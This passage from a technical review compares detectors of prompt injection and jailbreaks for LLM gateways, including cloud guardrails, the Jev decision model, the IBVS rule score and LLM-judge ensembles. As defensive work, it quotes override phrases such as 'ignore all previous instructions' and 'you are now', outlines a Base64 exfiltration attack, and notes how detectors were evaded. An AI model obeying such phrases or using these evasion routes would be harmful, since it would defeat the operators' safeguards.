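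*PromptShield* (Jacob and colleagues, 2025) compares detection rates at low FPRs, on both chat messages and the structured prompts that applications send. This addresses a weakness of earlier tests, which often reported a detector's overall accuracy or an average over all thresholds. Most of those thresholds would flag far too many benign requests for a busy gateway. The detectors in PromptShield's comparison are now old, but its method still suits a gateway better than reporting one rate at a default threshold.

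### Cloud guardrails on ordinary requests

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tests the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which it doesn't name. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The tests ran with every safety filter on at its strictest setting and ended before March 10, 2025, so the platforms have probably changed since.

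The test used 1,000 benign prompts, including general questions, mathematics, code and descriptions of images, and 123 attacks from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Human reviewers had judged each attack successful against a model. The last column below applies the measured rates to traffic in which 0.1% of requests are attacks.

| Platform | Attacks blocked at input | Benign prompts blocked at input | Share of alarms that would be correct |
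|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 114 of 123 (93%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 0.7% |

Platform 3 blocked two more attacks and 125 more benign prompts than Platform 2. Platform 1's precision is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. If its true FPR were 0.3%, a test of 1,000 benign prompts would still produce at most one false alarm about one time in five, but its precision would be only about 15%.

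The false alarms were concentrated in code review and mathematics. All seven on Platforms 1 and 2 were requests to review harmless code. Platform 3 blocked 25 code reviews and 95 mathematics questions, but only six questions about general knowledge. An overall FPR would therefore understate how often these filters block harmless requests to a coding assistant or a mathematics tutor.

Unit 42's FPRs are much lower than those for jailbreaks in BELLS-O, largely because its benign prompts have no jailbreak wrappers. The attacks also differ. Waibl and colleagues argue against testing detectors on collections such as JailbreakBench, because attackers tuned many of the prompts to particular models, so the results partly reflect those models. JailbreakBench was also public before Unit 42's test, so the platforms' developers could have trained on it.

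Unit 42 also ran the output filters alone, and they blocked at most two of the 123 harmful attempts on any platform. Often they had nothing to block because the model had refused, but they also missed some harmful answers when the model complied. Since a model can refuse an attack that the gateway misses, a detector's miss rate overstates the harm when the model behind it reliably refuses harmful requests.

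### Decision models in October 2026

The newest measurements are of Jev, a model from TypeSafe that answers questions about a text but doesn't generate text itself. A gateway can ask it whether a request is a prompt injection, and Jev returns the probability of "yes". TypeSafe trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities, which would make its output easier to add to a composite score than a judge's 1 or 0.

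*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev on established benchmarks for prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content and AI-generated text, and reports strong performance on all four. Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with the company's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency.

Jev's fixed output format stops an attacker from making it write arbitrary text, but not from influencing its answer. Wang and colleagues found that text in a user's message could push Jev towards a decision the attacker had chosen. They showed this on tasks such as routing support tickets and recognising cancellation requests, so the result doesn't show how often an attack could get past Jev when it is used as a detector. It does suggest that Jev shares the weakness of other LLM judges, and that an operator should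 test it on attacks addressed to the detector itself before treating its decisions as final.

Like any detector's scores, Jev's probabilities would need recalibrating on labelled requests from the gateway's own traffic. The BELLS-O and Unit 42 tests cannot replace those requests, because both used collected or constructed prompts and covered only single messages.

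## Controlled experiments that add rule signals to a classifier

Researchers can measure how much a signal adds to a classifier by training the classifier with and without it and testing both versions on the same prompts. BELLS-O compares finished detectors, so it cannot isolate this effect, but Akinrele and Gowda ran such an experiment in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). They wrote rules that produce a composite score with interaction terms, then combined them with several learned detectors. Most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance, and some combinations caught far fewer attacks than the learned detector did alone.

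### The Instruction Boundary Violation Score

The Instruction Boundary Violation Score (IBVS) measures signs that a prompt is trying to change whose instructions the model follows. The software applies NFKC normalisation, converts the text to lowercase and removes zero-width characters. It then searches for seven families of patterns:

| Rule family | Weight | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 3.6 | Attempts to ignore, forget or replace earlier instructions or safety rules, in English or German |
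| System spoofing | 3.1 | Markers such as "system:" or "developer:" that imitate a privileged source |
| Evasion | 2.8 | Requests to encode or disguise text, phrases about avoiding detection, long Base64-like strings |
| Tool directive | 1.8 | Risky instructions to use tools, such as running hidden commands |
| Role change | 1.2 | Phrases such as "you are now" or "act as" |
| Harmful subject | 0.9 | Terms for malware, credential theft, weapons and similar topics |
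| Procedure | 0.4 | Phrases such as "step by step" |

The two weakest kinds of evidence, procedural phrases and ordinary requests to call a tool, add to the score only if the prompt also contains stronger evidence, such as an override.

Some combinations add a further amount:

| Combination | Amount added |
|---|---|
| Override and system spoofing | 2.4 |
| A spoofing marker and an override verb within 140 characters of each other | 2.6 |
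| Evasion with an override, system spoofing or a tool directive | 2.0 |
| Harmful subject and evasion | 2.2 |
| Tool directive and system spoofing, with an override or evasion | 1.0 |
| Harmful subject and procedure, with evasion or a risky tool directive | Probably 0.8 |
| Any of three especially specific combinations: override with spoofing, the 140-character pair, or harm with evasion | 1.0 |

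The weight marked "probably 0.8" appears as 8.0 in a machine-converted copy of the paper. A weight of 8.0 would be three times the next-largest interaction weight and more than twice the weight of an override, but Akinrele and Gowda write that overrides and spoofing get the strongest weights. The correct value is therefore likely 0.8, but this is unconfirmed because none of their five scored examples uses the term.

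The score also falls by 1.2 if the prompt mentions research, homework, defence or a similar benign context, and by 1.0 if it discusses system prompts or prompt injection as a topic. Neither deduction applies if the prompt contains an override, evasion or a harmful subject. Prompts longer than 220 tokens lose 0.4, and those longer than 320 lose 0.6.

Finally, the software raises a yes-or-no alarm if any of these conditions holds:

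- An override and system spoofing occur together.
- A spoofing marker and an override verb occur within 140 characters of each other.
- A harmful subject and evasion occur together, and the score is at least 5.0.
- At least two of override, spoofing, evasion and risky tool use occur, and the score is at least 7.0.
- The score is at least 9.0.

### When the interaction term decides

One benchmark prompt tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, then encrypt a secret word into Base64 and send the result. The override contributes 3.6 and the encoding request 2.8. A plain weighted sum would give 6.4 and let the prompt through, because the two-signal alarm requires 7.0. The interaction term for evasion with an override adds 2.0, which raises the score to 8.4 and triggers the alarm.

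The published weights also give the totals for other pairs, if each family counts once and no deduction applies:

| Pair | Separate weights | Added for the combination | Total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override and evasion | 6.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 | Yes |
| System spoofing and evasion | 5.9 | 2.0 | 7.9 | Yes |
| Override and system spoofing | 6.7 | 3.4 | 10.1 | Yes |
| Harmful subject and evasion | 3.7 | 3.2 | 6.9 | Yes |
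| Evasion and risky tool directive | 4.6 | 2.0 | 6.6 | No |
| Override and risky tool directive | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | No |
| Override and role change | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | No |

No two weights add up to 7.0, so the interaction terms determine which pairs reach it. The 5.0 minimum for a harmful subject with evasion has no effect, because that pair scores at least 6.3 after the largest length deduction. An analyst who pastes a long encoded string from malware and asks what it does would therefore probably set off the alarm. The deduction for a defensive context would not apply, because the harmful subject and the encoded string both disable it.

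The security lecturer's prompt, which quotes "ignore your previous instructions", also gets no deduction, because the quotation counts as an override. It scores 3.6 and passes only because an alarm requires more than one signal. The developer's question about an encoded log line scores at most 2.8 and also passes. But IBVS doesn't decode anything, so an override hidden in Base64 would get the same score.

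IBVS measures the form of an attack much more than its intent. Two of the examples ask for help with privilege escalation and phishing by text message, and each scores only 0.9. A classic jailbreak that gives the model an unrestricted persona scores 4.8, which does not raise the alarm. The paper reports no error rates for the score or the alarm alone, so the experiments test IBVS only as an addition to other detectors.

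### Training on 694 prompts and testing on different ones

Akinrele and Gowda pooled 992 prompts from three public datasets of harmful requests and injections. They used 694 for training (504 attacks and 190 benign prompts), 149 for choosing thresholds and 149 for testing. They divided the pool in three different ways and trained the detectors on each split, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of training prompts. Three further test sets, the same for all splits, contain data from other sources:

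| Test set | Attacks | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 384 harmful requests from HarmBench | 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca |
| Standard injections | 1,993 from Qualifire's benchmark | 1,993 from the same benchmark |
| Hard negatives | 339 from a public injection dataset | 339 from NotInject |

The cleanest comparison uses RoBERTa, an encoder similar to DeBERTa. The researchers trained RoBERTa, froze it, and fed its output and the rule evidence into a logistic regression. One version received the rule evidence as a single IBVS total, and the other received each rule family as a separate feature. Because RoBERTa stayed the same, any change in the results comes from the added layer.

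The detection rates at 1% FPR use a threshold read off each test set's own benign prompts. An operator can't do this for future traffic, so these rates are somewhat optimistic. They can also depend on very few prompts. On the hard-negative set, a 1% FPR allows three false alarms, so four harmless prompts with very high scores could sharply lower the detection rate.

### What the rules added to RoBERTa

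The table shows detection at 1% FPR, averaged over the three splits, with the standard deviation between splits.

| Test set | RoBERTa alone | With the IBVS total | With separate rule features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 55.1% ± 9.9 | 56.3% ± 6.7 | 56.3% ± 6.7 |
| Broad | 43.6% ± 4.4 | 45.6% ± 2.6 | 45.6% ± 2.6 |
| Standard injections | 10.0% ± 2.1 | 9.9% ± 0.0 | 11.8% ± 0.6 |
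| Hard negatives | 11.1% ± 10.9 | 10.1% ± 0.7 | 27.9% ± 3.8 |

On the broad set, the gain of 2.0 points is smaller than the spread between splits for either version. That set contains harmful requests rather than injections, so there was little in it for rules about overrides and spoofing to detect. On standard injections, the gain of 1.8 points is also slightly smaller than RoBERTa's own spread between splits.

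The rise from 11.1% to 27.9% on hard negatives is the only large gain. RoBERTa's results on hard negatives varied widely, and the mean and standard deviation imply that at least one of its three runs caught fewer than 5% of attacks. The gain is about two and a half times its standard error, but with only three runs per version, a conventional significance test would require more than three times the standard error. Comparing the two versions split by split might give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only means and standard deviations.

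The gain also depends on the threshold. At 10% FPR, adding the rules lowered detection on hard negatives from 56.9% to 53.2%. It also lowered the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen benign prompt, from 0.834 to 0.762. The rules therefore improved the ranking among the highest-scoring prompts but made it worse overall. On standard injections, the AUC fell from 0.840 to 0.812.

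Macro-F1 on hard negatives also fell, from 0.636 to 0.606. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts. The researchers calculated it at a threshold they had chosen in advance on the validation prompts, as an operator would have to, so it is the measure closest to an operator's situation. It shows no benefit from the rules, but the fall is weak evidence of harm because it is smaller than the spread between splits (0.055 without the rules and 0.088 with them).

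It is unclear why separate features helped on hard negatives when the total did not. One plausible reason is that the total keeps the hand-set weights, whereas separate features let the regression learn which rule families are more reliable. For example, a total of 3.1 from a spoofing marker may deserve a different response from the same total from several weak cues.

Changing the encoder had a larger average effect than adding rules. DeBERTa alone caught 35.2% of attacks in the hard-negative test at 1% FPR, although its spread was 19.2 points. Protect AI's model, used without retraining, caught 33.3% of standard injections at 5% FPR, compared with 30.5% for RoBERTa with separate rule features. But Protect AI's model caught none of the attacks in the hard-negative test at 1% FPR, so no encoder was best on every test.

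Akinrele and Gowda conclude that the rules help most when a prompt openly manipulates the instruction hierarchy, and their subgroup analysis fits this view. For explicit injection patterns, a combination of embeddings and IBVS had the highest macro-F1, 0.725, but caught only 17.1% at 1% FPR. They say the group names are interpretations of results for prompts of different length and complexity, so the analysis is better treated as a hypothesis than as a test.

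### Combinations that caught fewer attacks

Before adding IBVS, the researchers gave their TF-IDF classifier a few yes-or-no keyword flags. The flags mark override language, references to system prompts, calls to disregard rules and role changes. On hard negatives, they nearly eliminated detection at low FPRs:

| Detector on hard negatives | Detection at 1% FPR | At 5% FPR | At 10% FPR | Macro-F1 |
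|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% | 0.808 |
| TF-IDF and flags | 1.1% | 4.7% | 14.3% | 0.621 |
| TF-IDF, flags and IBVS total | 1.3% | 5.7% | 14.8% | 0.651 |
| TF-IDF, flags and separate rule features | 1.2% | 6.4% | 15.8% | 0.654 |

At 1% FPR, the flags reduced the average number of attacks caught from about 79 to 4 out of 339. This loss is much clearer than any gain from adding rules to RoBERTa. At 5% FPR, detection fell by about 50 points, compared with a standard deviation between splits of 10 points without the flags and 3.5 with them. Adding IBVS recovered almost none of the loss. The researchers did not test IBVS with TF-IDF alone, so the flags may have hidden some benefit from the rules.

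A developer who tested only on prompts from the training sources would probably have kept the flags. On those prompts, macro-F1 rose from 0.595 to 0.642 with flags and to 0.689 with both flags and separate rule features. Detection at 1% FPR also rose slightly, from 27.6% to 29.2%.

Correlated errors are a likely explanation. TF-IDF already gives weight to words such as "ignore", and the flags respond to much the same wording. The training data contain only 190 benign prompts, and few of them are likely to include this wording, so the regression could learn to treat a flag as strong evidence of an attack. The words and the flags would then produce the same false alarms on NotInject's harmless prompts. Detection was still only 14.3% when the threshold allowed 33 false alarms, so dozens of harmless prompts must have scored higher than most of the attacks.

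On the broad set, a classifier based on embeddings caught 18.7% of attacks at 1% FPR. Detection fell to 2.2% when the researchers added learned fusion, a different way of combining signals that leaves confident scores alone and rescores uncertain prompts using word-based and rule-based evidence. Macro-F1 rose from 0.717 to 0.736, so reporting it alone would have hidden the drop in detection.

A mean detection rate of 2.2% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, implies that two runs caught nothing at 1% FPR and the third caught about 6.5%. By the same reasoning, at least two of the three runs caught nothing on each of the other test sets. A related design that sends uncertain prompts to a different classifier caught nothing at 1% FPR in any run on any test set.

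Such consistent failures suggest a problem with the scale of the scores rather than with the evidence. If the fusion step gives some uncertain benign prompts higher scores than the embedding model gives to obvious attacks, those prompts will use up the few false alarms allowed. Many tied scores at the top could have the same effect, because no threshold can separate them. Either cause would fit the results on the broad set, where performance fell mostly at the strictest setting. At 10% FPR, learned fusion caught slightly more attacks than the embedding model, 55.2% against 52.7%.

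Both explanations are inferences. Akinrele and Gowda report no correlations between the detectors' errors, and although they also suspect poor calibration, they ran no calibration study. They recommend trying temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one constant. This does not change how a single detector ranks prompts, so it could not have changed that detector's detection rate at 1% FPR in these tests. It might help a combination, however, by putting the detectors' scores on a common scale before they are combined.

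Rules can also raise macro-F1 without improving the ranking. On standard injections, the embedding classifier with a "boost" from IBVS had the highest macro-F1 in the study, 0.730, compared with 0.715 for the classifier alone. But the two had identical detection rates at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR. Although the boost must have changed some decisions at the chosen threshold, the reported results don't show that it would catch more attacks at the same FPR.

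### Ten rule features beside DeBERTa

Ji, Li and Mao (2025), in *Detection Method for Prompt Injection by Integrating Pre-trained Model and Heuristic Feature Engineering*, report a more consistent benefit. Their detector uses DeBERTa to turn the prompt into a vector and a set of rules to produce ten yes-or-no features. A small neural network takes both as input and classifies the prompt as an attack or not. Unlike a weighted sum, the network can learn interactions between the rules and the text.

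Eight features are word lists for themes such as ignoring instructions, urgency, praise, secrecy and role-play. The researchers built the lists from frequent words in the training data's attacks and added synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Of the other two features, one detects three or more question-and-answer pairs and the other detects repeated words.

A single listed word activates a feature, and many of the listed words are ordinary. "Is it a great time to ask my manager for a personal loan?" activates four of the eight word lists, because "great" counts as praise, "time" as urgency, "manager" as a claim to authority and "personal" as secrecy. The features are therefore useful only if the network learns during training when to ignore them. Ji and colleagues tried to teach it this by adding 3,000 generated prompts, which include both attacks and harmless examples with the same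 patterns.

The researchers trained on 10,400 prompts and tested on about 1,300 similar ones, then on two outside datasets. The detection rates below are as reported, and the false positive rates (FPRs) are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Test set | DeBERTa alone: detection / FPR | With word lists: detection / FPR | With all ten features: detection / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
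| Similar to training | 93.3% / 0.3% | 95.6% / 0.8% | 98.6% / 1.3% |
| ivanleomk-v2 | 91.7% / 4.5% | 92.2% / 2.5% | 93.9% / 3.5% |
| deepset-v2 | 77.9% / 5.5% | 79.2% / 3.0% | 84.3% / 2.0% |

The gain held on both outside datasets, where the full detector also raised fewer false alarms than DeBERTa alone. On ivanleomk-v2, it caught nine more of the 412 attacks and flagged seven benign prompts instead of nine. On deepset-v2, false alarms fell from 11 to 4 out of 200.

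On data like the training set, however, the rules increased false alarms from about 2 to 10. If attacks made up 0.1% of traffic, precision would fall from roughly 27% to 7%. Those estimates are based on very few false alarms, but the drop in precision is a concern for a busy gateway. The full detector also had lower precision than PIGuard on all three datasets, although it caught more attacks.

Some of the paper's figures for the full detector conflict. On the training-like set, the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 98.7%, but the paper gives 97.94%. If the reported accuracy and precision are correct, recall was about 96.6%, not the reported 98.6%. The same calculation for deepset-v2 gives a recall of 82.4% instead of 84.3%. Even with these lower figures, the rules would increase recall over DeBERTa alone by 3.3 points on the training-like set and 4.5 points on deepset-v2.

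The experiment also has no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the gains vary from run to run. Akinrele and Gowda's standard deviations were often several points, and variation of that size could account for the two-point gain on ivanleomk-v2. Ji and colleagues also did not measure detection at a fixed FPR or test on hard negatives, where Akinrele and Gowda's keyword flags hurt performance most. The evidence supports a modest gain on ordinary injection datasets, but it doesn't show whether that gain would hold in traffic with many harmless prompts that contain suspicious wording.

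The researchers also put the full detector in front of five language models and sent 251 attacks. Successful attacks fell from 73 to 26 with GPT-4o and from 180 to 36 with the open model GLM-4-9B. This shows that the detector can protect a model, but the researchers did not repeat the test with DeBERTa alone, so the results do not show how much the rules contributed.

### Rules that bring new information

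Rules can add little to a strong text classifier when both use the same text. On the same holdout set, Corll's 75 patterns caught 14.1% of attacks and the character-based linear classifier caught 96.0%. Blocking any input that either detector flagged could have raised detection by at most four percentage points, because the classifier missed only 4.0% of attacks.

A weak starting detector leaves more room for improvement. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added a new signal to a set of pattern rules in prompt-shield, an open-source detector that Munirathinam develops. The signal aligns a request with known attack phrases word by word, much as biologists align genetic sequences, and gives partial credit for synonyms. On deepset's prompts, detection rose from 1.7% to 23.3% with no additional false alarms among 56 benign prompts. On NotInject, false alarms rose from 3 to 13 out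 of 339, an increase that a small set of ordinary benign prompts would have missed.

The new signal also depends on attackers not knowing how it works. In a preliminary test, it caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of the 20 after an adversary took its synonym table into account. Munirathinam therefore treats it as one defence among several.

Rules may contribute more when they use information the text classifier does not receive. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) studies assistants that read email and can send messages. Hand-made counts of override phrases, urgent language and similar features made little difference to the paper's TF-IDF detector. The researchers also tested checks that compare the user's request with the retrieved email, such as whether the email introduces a new recipient or asks for an action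 the user did not request. Adding these checks to a logistic regression that already combined several detectors raised mean F1 across five benchmarks from 0.348 to 0.406.

An F1 of 0.406 is still low, and the test covered email agents rather than general gateway traffic. But the result suggests a use for the labelled fields in an API request. If the application uses them to separate the user's message from retrieved text, a gateway can check the text for requests the user did not make, which a classifier cannot do from the document alone.

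Training on hard negatives had a much larger effect on false alarms. One of Hashmi and colleagues' text detectors flagged 65.2% of NotInject prompts, and adding NotInject examples to its training data reduced this to 0.6%. The training and test examples came from the same collection of 339 prompts, so the detector may have learned that collection's style as well as how to distinguish benign prompts from injections in general. The change also lowered F1 on a separate benchmark of indirect injections from 0.770 to 0.730.

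## Experiments that combine several models

Adding rules to a classifier brought small or unstable gains. Researchers and vendors have also combined several trained models. Some average the models' scores, some let any one model block a request, and others run a model that needs little compute first and pass the requests it is unsure about to one that needs more. The most convincing gain comes from combining two models that use different information, since combining models that process the same text often helps little.

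### LLM judges on government chatbot traffic

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, runs an LLM judge in front of public-service chatbots. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested candidate judges on 770 benign prompts and 159 attacks. They picked the benign prompts by hand from the chatbots' traffic and included hard negatives, such as a request to "change the system prompt" so that answers stay under 600 characters. GPT-4o generated the attacks, many of which present a request as fiction, research, role-play or code.

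The judge sees the whole conversation and works through four steps:

1. It sets aside any academic, fictional, historical or code framing to find the underlying request.
2. It drafts a classification by choosing a category, such as "workflow instruction" or "safety bypass attempt", and rating the potential harm.
3. It criticises its own draft, for example by asking whether a flagged request is only a firmly worded instruction.
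4. It gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence.

The software then converts the verdict into a score. "Safe" becomes 0, 0.2 or 0.4 as confidence falls, and "attack" becomes 0.6, 0.8 or 1 as confidence rises. The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5, with false-positive rates calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Detection rate | FPR | F1 | Seconds per prompt |
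|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 78.6% | 0.4% | 0.871 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 89.3% | 3.6% | 0.863 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 83.0% | 1.9% | 0.863 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview as judge | 91.8% | 4.8% | 0.854 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 86.8% | 3.9% | 0.844 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.804 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 54.1% | 9.6% | 0.539 | 1.0 |
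| Protect AI's encoder | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.355 | 0.04 |
| Prompt Guard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.226 | 0.04 |

GovTech deployed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite because it is fast. With a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.87, it caught 138 attacks and flagged 30 benign prompts. GPT-5.1 flagged only three benign prompts but missed 34 attacks. Their F1 scores are close on the test set, where 17% of prompts are attacks. But if attacks made up 0.1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, about 17% of GPT-5.1's alarms would be correct, compared with 2% of Flash-Lite's. Both false positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer benign prompts that resemble attacks.

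The comparison with the encoders is less fair, because the judge's instructions contain GovTech's own definition of an attack. That definition includes "Explain how phishing works" unless the user also mentions recognising or preventing phishing. One of the sample attacks is a question about how communities can organise in response to government policies, which many operators would consider harmless. Prompt Guard is designed to detect attempts to override instructions, so it would miss such a prompt. The GPT judges may also have benefited because GPT-4o wrote the attacks, much as one Mistral judge in BELLS-O seemed to benefit from text by another Mistral model.

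The study's figures for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails are not usable. A precision of 7.1% and a recall of 37.1% imply that the filter caught 59 attacks and flagged 767 of the 770 benign prompts. Swapping the filter's two output labels would give 100 attacks caught and three false alarms, which is believable for a commercial filter. Le and colleagues do not comment on the row, so a labelling mistake is only a guess. Still, these numbers are weak support for their conclusion that the judges outperform Amazon's product.

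### What a second, third or fourth judge adds

Le and colleagues combined five of the judges in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. In an example with two judges and a threshold of 0.8, the first judge gives a prompt 0.4 and the second gives it 1. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total is 0.76 and the prompt passes. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the total is 0.82 and the system flags it. This contradicts the paper, which uses these two settings as an example of different weights that always lead to the same decision. The paper's broader argument still holds, because two judges with six possible scores each can produce only 36 pairs of scores, so a fine enough grid search can try every distinct rule of this kind.

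The researchers did not tune the weights on the prompts used to score them. They divided the data into five parts, chose the weights and threshold on four, tested on the fifth and averaged the results over all five arrangements. They chose the thresholds for single judges in the same way, so these F1 scores differ slightly from those above. The diagonal shows each judge alone:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 | Gemini 2.0 |
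|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.8800 | 0.8964 | 0.8860 | 0.8760 | 0.8820 |
| GPT-5-mini | | 0.8629 | 0.8869 | 0.8473 | 0.8567 |
| Haiku 4.5 | | | 0.8630 | 0.8459 | 0.8352 |
| Gemini 3 | | | | 0.8560 | 0.8475 |
| Gemini 2.0 | | | | | 0.8426 |

Four of the ten pairs beat the better of their two members. The largest improvement by that measure, 0.024, comes from GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5, but that pair is only 0.007 better than GPT-5.1 alone. Larger groups rarely improved on the best smaller group they contained:

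| Judges | F1 | Change from best smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Haiku 4.5 | 0.9014 | +0.0050 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 | 0.8989 | +0.0025 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 | 0.8885 | −0.0079 |
| GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.0, Gemini 3 | 0.8820 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-5.1, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 | 0.8785 | −0.0075 |
| GPT-5-mini, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 | 0.8779 | −0.0090 |
| GPT-5.1, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 | 0.8747 | −0.0113 |
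| GPT-5-mini, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 | 0.8709 | −0.0160 |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0, Gemini 3 | 0.8503 | −0.0064 |
| Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0, Gemini 3 | 0.8365 | −0.0110 |
| All except Gemini 2.0 | 0.8988 | −0.0026 |
| All except Haiku 4.5 | 0.8885 | −0.0104 |
| All except Gemini 3 | 0.8884 | −0.0130 |
| All except GPT-5.1 | 0.8674 | −0.0105 |
| All except GPT-5-mini | 0.8688 | −0.0132 |

Le and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting signals among the judges, but overfitting is at least as likely an explanation. If the search can give a judge a weight of zero or close to it, a larger group can always match the best smaller one on the four parts used for tuning. A loss on the fifth part then means the chosen weights did not transfer. Each search used only about 127 attacks, and every extra judge made it easier to fit the peculiarities of those attacks.

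The gains are also small. The increase from 0.880 to 0.896 means about five or six fewer errors among 929 prompts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The best of the 25 combinations will look somewhat better than it is, because its rank is partly due to luck.

The paper also reports no FPR for any combination, which is a more serious problem for a gateway. An F1 of about 0.897 could mean 130 attacks caught with one false alarm, or 135 caught with seven. At the FPRs these counts imply, a million benign requests would produce roughly 1,300 or 9,100 false alarms. The judges run in parallel, so a pair that includes GPT-5.1 takes at least four seconds. Le and colleagues therefore recommend GPT-5.1 with GPT-5-mini for labelling data offline, and use a single judge on live traffic.

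### Averaging and stacking small classifiers

Small classifiers can run together with little delay. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that averages the probabilities from three small recurrent networks, each of which reads a prompt in both directions. One network raises few false alarms, and another catches more jailbreaks because its training data contained equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts. The third sorts prompts into 15 classes and contributes its estimated probability that the prompt is not benign. Together, the networks take about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

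On 50 synthetic prompts, the averaged ensemble reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single network. The difference is only a few errors, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts may repeat attack patterns from the training data. Both scores also use the threshold that worked best for each model on the same 50 prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble's F1 was only 0.77, so the choice of threshold mattered more than the averaging.

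A second test used 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, which the networks had not seen. The F1 score rose from 0.667 for the best single network to 0.714 for the ensemble. However, the reported rates imply that half of the prompts were harmful, and a detector that flags everything would also score 0.667 on such a set. The ensemble caught 85% of harmful prompts but flagged 53% of benign ones, even with the threshold that gave the best F1 on these prompts. Averaging improved the ranking (AUC rose from 0.650 to 0.747), but not enough for a gateway. On the same prompts, the general-purpose model Mistral 7B caught 87% of harmful prompts and flagged 19% of benign ones.

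Averaging lets a low score offset a high one, whereas Rao and colleagues let any stage of their pipeline block a prompt. They count "benign" as the positive class, which makes their results easy to misread. The 96.5% "specificity" of their linear classifier is the share of attacks it detected, and its 87.0% "sensitivity" means it blocked 13.0% of benign prompts. They confuse the two measures themselves when they present the 96.5% as evidence that the classifier rarely blocks benign prompts.

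The counts of blocked attacks show what each stage added to the others:

| Stages | Attacks blocked, of 1,456 |
|---|---|
| Toxicity and jailbreak encoders | 737 |
| The encoders and the library of known attacks | 737 |
| The encoders, the library, YARA rules and ShieldGemma | 957 |
| Linear classifier | 1,405 |
| Linear classifier, the encoders and the library | 1,405 |

The library blocked nothing that the encoders had missed, and neither of them blocked anything that the linear classifier had missed. The YARA rules did better, blocking at least 153 of the 220 additional attacks caught by the rules and ShieldGemma together, since ShieldGemma alone blocked only about 67. (The counts for single stages are calculated from the reported rates.) This fits Yang's finding that rules and language models tend to miss different cases, though here the rules were making up for a weak starting point.

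Rao and colleagues report no false-positive rate for the full stack. That rate can't be lower than the linear classifier's 13.0%, because a later stage can't unblock a prompt. The two encoders alone blocked 5.5% of benign prompts, so they may have raised the stack's false-positive rate without catching any extra attacks.

The full stack's attack success rate of 0% is partly due to the model behind it, gpt-oss-20b. The stack let 51 attacks through, and all of them failed against the model. With only the encoders and the library in front, 719 attacks got through, and the model refused or failed to carry out all but 15.

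### One encoder with a separate output for each category

Running several complete models repeats much of the same computation. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) avoids this with a multi-task design in which one encoder processes the prompt and two small networks then score it separately for jailbreaks and injections. The operator still gets a score for each category, but most of the computation happens only once. Datta and Rajasekar work for Javelin, which sells AI security products.

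They compared it with four designs that use the same encoder, ModernBERT-large:

| What follows the encoder | JavelinBench: detection / FPR | BIPIA: detection / FPR | ToxicChat: detection / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 83.8% / 9.1% | 77.6% / 0.0% | 75.0% / 2.2% |
| A deeper network | 91.7% / 4.4% | 91.0% / 22.4% | 98.0% / 1.2% |
| Random forest | 72.6% / 5.7% | 79.1% / 17.2% | 52.5% / 0.7% |
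| XGBoost | 72.2% / 2.7% | 83.6% / 25.9% | 53.4% / 1.0% |
| Two networks, one per category | 91.3% / 1.9% | 86.6% / 22.4% | 96.6% / 1.1% |

A random forest and XGBoost each combine many decision trees. In both designs, the trees classify the output of the already trained encoder. Both caught far fewer attacks than the deeper network on JavelinBench and ToxicChat, so adding a different type of classifier did not help by itself.

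The deeper network is the closest comparison for the multi-task design, which separates the categories. Separating them cut the FPR from 4.4% to 1.9% on JavelinBench, with almost the same detection rate. On BIPIA, a small set of indirect injections, detection fell by 4.5 points and the FPR stayed at 22.4%. On ToxicChat, the two designs were nearly equal. The clearest benefit was therefore on JavelinBench, the vendor's own benchmark, and part of it may come from the extra search for training settings that the multi-task model received.

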